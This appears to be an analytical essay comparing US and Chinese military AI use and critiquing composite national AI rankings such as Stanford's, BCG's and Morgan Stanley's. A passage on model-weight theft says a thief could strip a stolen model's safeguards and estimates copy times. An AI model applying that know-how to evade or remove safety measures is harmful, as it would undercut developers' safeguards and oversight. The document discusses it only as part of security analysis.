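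Much of the public evidence on how the Chinese military uses AI comes from purchasing notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and counted 1,560 suppliers. Most suppliers that won more than one contract came from outside the traditional state-owned arms industry. The Chinese military can evidently buy from civilian companies, but the notices all predate DeepSeek's R1, so they can't show how it has used the strongest domestic models.

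*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) examined later notices and found a dozen tenders from military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A few months earlier, a US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records, a figure Reuters could not verify. The official also counted organisations linked to the defence industry, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither number measures the extent of military use.

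A tender describes what a unit wants and an award names the supplier, but neither shows that the system arrived, worked or reached any soldiers. A supplier may mention DeepSeek mainly because the name attracts buyers. But secret purchases don't appear in public notices, and a unit can download a free model without issuing a tender. Counts of notices can therefore overstate or understate military use, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows which error is larger.

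Research claims have similar limits. Reuters described a DeepSeek-based system from Xi'an Technological University that, according to its developers, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That claim is about speed, and an officer would also need to know how many of the assessments were right.

### Signs of military deployment

| Sign | Example | What it leaves open |
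|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon for up to $200 million | How much the Pentagon spent, and on what |
| Budgets | $13.4 billion requested by the Pentagon for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 | How much pays for frontier AI and how much for drones and ships |
| Exercises | Drills in which soldiers appear with drones or robot dogs | Whether a person was steering them |
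| Reported operations | American operations in Venezuela and Iran | Which model took part, and whether it helped |
| New commands | China's Information Support Force, created in April 2024 | Whether the new organisation has working systems |

Reported operations are the closest of these kinds of evidence to actual use. Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) states that AI use was confirmed in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran. The commission behind the report included executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The report's opening account gives no details of the tasks involved, so it supports the claim that the military used AI, but not that AI gave it an advantage.

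According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court's opinion mentions media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. These records are good evidence that Claude had become part of the software supporting real operations, but they don't show that it chose targets or controlled weapons.

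Court files also made public the emails, contract terms and testing procedures behind the American deployment. China has no comparable public record. Counting documented uses therefore tends to overstate the American lead in military AI.

### From release to fielded use

Published timings measure quite different things.

| Step | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing Anthropic for secret work | Start of vetting | Top Secret clearance | 18 months |
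| Replacing Claude | Designation, 3 March 2026 | Pentagon reported to have stopped using it, 5 October | 7 months |
| Trying Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | Reported deployment at the NSA, April | Weeks |
| Showing DeepSeek in a military vehicle | Release of R1, 20 January 2025 | State-owned Norinco's P60, February 2025 | Weeks |

None of these is the time from a model's release to its routine use by troops. Norinco displayed a vehicle but did not show that any unit had it. The NSA already had computing staff who could use a hacking model from the first day. The seven months for replacing Claude may be the best guide to large systems that many people depend on, though they include time to choose suppliers and retrain users. Once a company has its clearance, later models should arrive faster because only the testing has to be repeated. Hegseth's January memorandum set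 a goal of 30 days from public release.

These delays are as long as the gap between the two countries' models. The trailing country's lag in fielded models equals its lag at release, plus its fielding time, minus the leader's. Suppose Chinese models come out five months behind American ones. If the American military needs eight months to field a model and the Chinese military needs three, both will field equally good models at the same time. If the fielding times are reversed, the American military will be ten months ahead. No public source gives reliable fielding times for both militaries, so a lead measured on released models can't be converted into a military lead.

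### Copies of the leader's model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every other state can download them the same day. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, the open model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce it. Likewise, any foreign army can run the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese. The developer's country keeps only the advantages of better chips, secret data and people who know how to use the model.

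Theft can do the same to a closed model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to breaking into its network, and concludes that no developer could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states. The 1.4 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take about three hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second, and hackers have already taken nearly three times as much data from the training-data company Mercor. A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves its machines. For example, the same copy would take 130 days at one megabit a second.

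Stealing a model yields more than distilling it does, because the thief has the model itself and can remove its safeguards and train other models on its full output probabilities. A single eight-chip server would be enough to use it for some kinds of hacking or intelligence analysis, so a shortage of chips does less to stop a thief than to stop a rival from training its own model. Serving a whole army or running thousands of agents would still take many chips.

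The benefit of stealing a model also fades. If Chinese developers are five months behind, stealing a model on its release day would bring China level with the frontier at once, but those developers would have matched the model five months later. China would have to keep stealing new models to stay level. The company that built the model may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy. An outside observer would see the same lag between the two countries' public models, even though the gap between the models their governments can use had closed.

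## What do composite national rankings add?

The United States leads in compute and China in electricity, while the United Arab Emirates is ahead of both in the share of people who use AI. A composite index combines indicators like these into one score per country. The people who build it choose the indicators and their weights, and those choices can determine which country ranks first. In 2026, the American bank Morgan Stanley produced two scorecards with opposite winners. The marks in one, from March, add up to 25 for the United States and 22 for China. The other, which the financial blog ZeroHedge reported late in the year, gave China 73 points and the United States 72.

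### From indicators to a score

Building an index takes four steps: choose the indicators, put them on a common scale, give each one a weight, and add them up.

The choice of indicators depends partly on what is easy to collect. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) narrowed 56 candidates for tracking Brazil's AI policy to 30, based on how often other countries' strategies used each one and how feasible it was to collect. Anyone who ranks dozens of countries faces the same constraint on data collection. Patents are easy to count almost everywhere, whereas few laboratories disclose how much compute they use for research.

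The method used to put indicators on a common scale can matter as much as their weights. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives private AI investment in 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. On a linear scale where no investment scores 0 and the United States scores 100, China scores 4. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in investment adds the same number of points, China scores 61 if $100 million scores 0 and the United States still scores 100.

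The consulting firm BCG (2026) scores countries on most of its indicators by dividing each country's value by the leader's, so the leader gets 1. It does this even for the average score of a country's frontier models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale with no natural zero. If American models averaged 150 and Chinese models 143, China would get 0.95. If Epoch had set its scale 100 points lower, the same models would average 50 and 43, and China would get 0.86.

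Two invented countries illustrate the effect of weights. Country A is strong in compute and models, and country B is strong in energy and use.

| | Compute | Models | Energy | Use | Equal weights | Compute counts double | Energy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 95 | 40 | 60 | 71.25 | 75 | 65 |
| Country B | 30 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 71.25 | 63 | 76 |

With equal weights the two countries tie. Doubling the weight of compute puts A 12 points ahead, and doubling the weight of energy puts B 11 points ahead. Drawing the four weights at random, with every combination equally likely, puts A first 49 per cent of the time. The total is therefore almost no help in judging which country is stronger until somebody explains why one input should count for more.

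### What the best-known rankings measure

Stanford's index is the most widely cited. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024) describes its 42 indicators for 36 countries, in eight groups weighted by a panel of experts. In the next edition, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*.

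"Vibrancy" is broader than frontier capability. The groups include public opinion, governance and responsible AI, which may affect how well a country adapts to the technology but don't show whether it can build the best model. India gets more than half of China's score without having a model near the frontier. The points have no unit outside the index, so an American score about twice China's doesn't mean that the United States is twice as capable.

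The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, covers more countries than Stanford's ranking. Its 2024 edition ranked 83 countries on 122 indicators. It had the same top two as Stanford's edition of that year, but put Singapore third, where Stanford put Britain.

BCG compares the United States, China and several smaller powers on 19 variables. It sorts these into capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute, and averages the variables within each group except data. It sensibly doesn't combine the six groups into one score. If someone did average them equally, the tested capability of frontier models would make up one thirty-sixth of the total, or 2.8 per cent. Two variables count highly cited papers, one counts leading researchers by their publications, and another, the share of top research institutions, probably also relies on publications. Together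 these four would make up about 17 per cent, six times the share for model capability.

Morgan Stanley's scorecards are simpler. In *Who is leading the global AI race?*, Zentner (2026) gives each country up to five points for each of six factors, but no totals. The United States leads by two points in private investment, one in supply chains, and half a point each in talent and models. China leads by half a point each in government policy and "scaling capacity", which covers computing power, data centres and energy.

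The bank's later scorecard has nine factors. *China's AI Accelerators* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, April 2026), also published by Morgan Stanley, had already scored the two countries from zero to ten on each of nine factors: wafer production, chip packaging, memory, servers, optical networking, software optimisation for language models, data-centre space, power supply and policy support. If the later scorecard used the same factors, the highest possible total is 90.

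That list describes an industry that makes and houses AI hardware. It leaves out model performance, the number of chips a country has and investor spending, so a Chinese lead of one point would not contradict the American lead on Zentner's broader list. It also counts power supply and policy support as much as wafer production, for which export controls keep China from buying the best machines. The April note gives neither a method nor any weights. It advises investors to favour two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Iluvatar, and discloses that the bank seeks business from companies it covers. A high opinion of China's supply chain supports that advice, though the bank may sincerely hold it.

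| Ranking | Countries | What goes into it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 | 36 | 42 indicators in eight groups | United States 78.60, China 36.95 |
| Tortoise, 2024 | 83 | 122 indicators | United States first, China second |
| BCG, 2026 | United States, China and several others | 19 variables in six groups | No overall total |
| Zentner, March 2026 | 2 | Six factors | United States 25, China 22 when added |
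| Morgan Stanley, late 2026 | 2 | Nine factors | China 73, United States 72, as reported |

### When a surplus can't make up for a shortage

Adding scores assumes that more of one thing can make up for less of another. If country B lost all its compute, it could no longer train or run a model, yet its surplus of electricity would help keep its average at 63.75, down from 71.25.

Multiplying the scores avoids this. The fourth root of the product of the four scores is 67 for A and 65 for B. If B's compute score then fell from 30 to 10, its overall score would drop to 50, and with no compute it would be zero. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to this kind of average in 2010, so that a country could no longer fully offset a bad result in health with a good one in income.

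In one of its six groups, data, BCG multiplies mobile broadband subscriptions by their affordability, each on the common scale. For compute, it averages total data-centre capacity with a score for access to the best AI chips. China has 31 gigawatts of capacity and the United States just over 50, so China gets about 0.6 on the first part. Even if it gets 0.5 for chip access, the lowest score BCG mentions, its average is about 0.56, which implies an American lead of less than two to one. In a footnote, BCG cites the research firm Exponential View's estimate that the American lead in AI computing power is eight to one. BCG used total capacity because it could find no comparable public data on AI compute, though Epoch's customs-based estimates now fill part of that gap.

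Zentner's marks have the same weakness. China gets the higher mark for scaling capacity because of its electricity, although Zentner also writes that China lacks access to the best chips and that the United States has more than 60 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. The United States gets four points for supply chains, even though both countries depend on Taiwan for nearly all advanced chips. If that supply stopped and the American mark fell to zero, the American total would fall only from 25 to 21, even though the country would lose most new accelerators.

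Critical inputs can be cheap, and an index that weights by spending would give little weight to them. Rhodium Group points out that China could use its hold over magnets and batteries to disrupt foreign production of robots and other devices that run AI. It assesses each layer of the industry separately and compares China with the United States and its partners as a group.

Multiplying scores is not always right either. A country can train a frontier model even if few of its people use AI, so low use should not pull the whole score towards zero. For chips and electricity, the scarcer of the two sets the limit. An analyst who knows how two inputs work together should calculate the result directly instead of averaging their scores.

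### Papers, patents, people and money

Most composite indices rely heavily on indicators that are easy to count, some of which relate much more closely to frontier capability than others.

| Indicator | United States | China | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to AI papers | 12.6% | 20.6% | Influence of published research |
| Share of AI patents | At most 30.3% | 69.7% | Inventions that companies and universities chose to patent |
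| Notable models in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Number of active developers and releases |
| Elite researchers by workplace | Nearly two-thirds | About 10% | Where authors of selected conference papers work |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Money from outside investors |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies in 2025 | More than $400 billion | $63 billion | Ability to build and equip data centres |

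Ranking countries by papers and citations would put China first, even though every frontier model on Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. Chinese researchers write 23.2 per cent of the world's AI papers and receive more citations than Americans. One reason for the mismatch is that frontier companies keep many of their best methods secret. DeepSeek, for example, received the citations for publishing techniques that American companies had already found. Another is that "AI papers" include a lot of work outside frontier AI, such as recognising crop diseases in photographs. Still, having many researchers who can read and improve on new methods helps a country keep up. BCG makes this argument, crediting China's research with supporting its "fast follower" approach.

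Patents are even weaker evidence. Inventors must publish their method to get a patent, so a laboratory that relies on secrecy has a reason not to apply. A university or company, meanwhile, may file many applications to meet a target or earn a subsidy. BCG tries to correct for this by also scoring patents on the markets they cover and how often later patents cite them. That helps separate useful patents from useless ones, but a valuable patent for a factory camera doesn't show whether a country can build the best language model.

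The number of notable models is more relevant to frontier AI, but it counts a minor model the same as the best one of the year. China's total doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, a year in which its lag on Epoch's index grew. The count is more useful for showing how many developers a country has, which affects whether its government can replace a developer that refuses its terms.

Talent figures depend on whether they count people by birthplace or workplace. Zentner cites a tracker by MacroPolo, a research group, which counts researchers as elite if NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, selected their papers for oral presentation. About a tenth of these elite researchers work for Chinese organisations, but nearly half of the wider top fifth of researchers were born in China. Workplace matters more for building the next model, while birthplace suggests how many people China might attract back.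 BCG also uses job titles on LinkedIn, which closed its last app for mainland China in 2023, so that variable probably undercounts Chinese engineers.

The movement of AI scholars between countries may give an earlier warning. The Next Web reports Stanford's finding that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with much of the decline in the last year. Those who came earlier can stay, so the fall in arrivals affects the total number of researchers in American laboratories slowly. The figure also doesn't show how many of the scholars who didn't come would have worked on frontier models.

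Investment is more closely related to frontier capability because it pays for chips, but the 23-to-1 ratio in private investment overstates the difference. Stanford warns that its data probably understate Chinese spending, since databases of private deals don't include state-backed funds. BCG includes government venture funds for this reason. Another $16 billion from state-backed funds would lower the ratio to 10 to 1. Private investment figures also omit what companies such as Google and ByteDance spend from their own profits, and they can include circular deals, in which a chip designer invests in a laboratory that then buys the designer's chips.

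Capital spending avoids most of these problems. The American lead in capital spending by large technology companies is just over six to one, close to published estimates of the lead in compute. But the figures include some spending on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and they leave out private laboratories that rent their machines.

Even a simple count of infrastructure can mislead. Stanford counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but by BCG's figures their total capacity is only about 1.6 times China's. The count gives a small server hall the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips, and the capacity figure includes machines used for work other than AI, such as storing email. Neither measures AI compute, so any match with the eightfold US lead in AI compute would be a coincidence.

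An index that includes AI use can also raise a country's score for using models developed elsewhere. CSIS notes that American companies increasingly rely on Chinese open-weight models, so part of the United States' score for use depends on Chinese work.

### What the indices do well

Composite rankings can help a country with no frontier developer, which learns little from test scores and capability lags. A minister in France or South Korea, which came sixth and seventh in the 2024 edition of Stanford's ranking, can use an index to see whether the country is weak in research, investment or infrastructure compared with similar countries. The separate scores are more useful for this than the total.

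Stanford HAI is also open about the weights in its *Global Vibrancy Tool*. The defaults reflect its own team's judgement, but users can change them. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, research director Vanessa Parli calls this feature unique among national AI indices. A reader who thinks patents deserve no weight can remove them and see how the ranking changes, which a chart of final scores doesn't allow.

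The tool also has yearly rankings going back to 2017, which can show gradual change that a single comparison would miss. Comparisons across years should use a single edition, because the method can change between editions. Britain was third in the 2024 edition and India was third in the 2025 one, but Stanford had changed its data sources and added measures in between, so India may have risen without any change in the country. Annual indices are also slow for a field where the best model changes every few months. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025) came out in November of that year, and Stanford HAI planned the next update for the end of 2026.

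Changing the weights is a good way to test any ranking. With random weights on Zentner's six factors, the United States would come first about 94 per cent of the time, so its lead there hardly depends on the weights. It does depend on the choice of factors, because the two countries tie at 16 points each without private investment and supply chains. The 73-to-72 result is much more fragile. One extra point for the United States on any of the nine factors would produce a tie, and two extra points would reverse the order.
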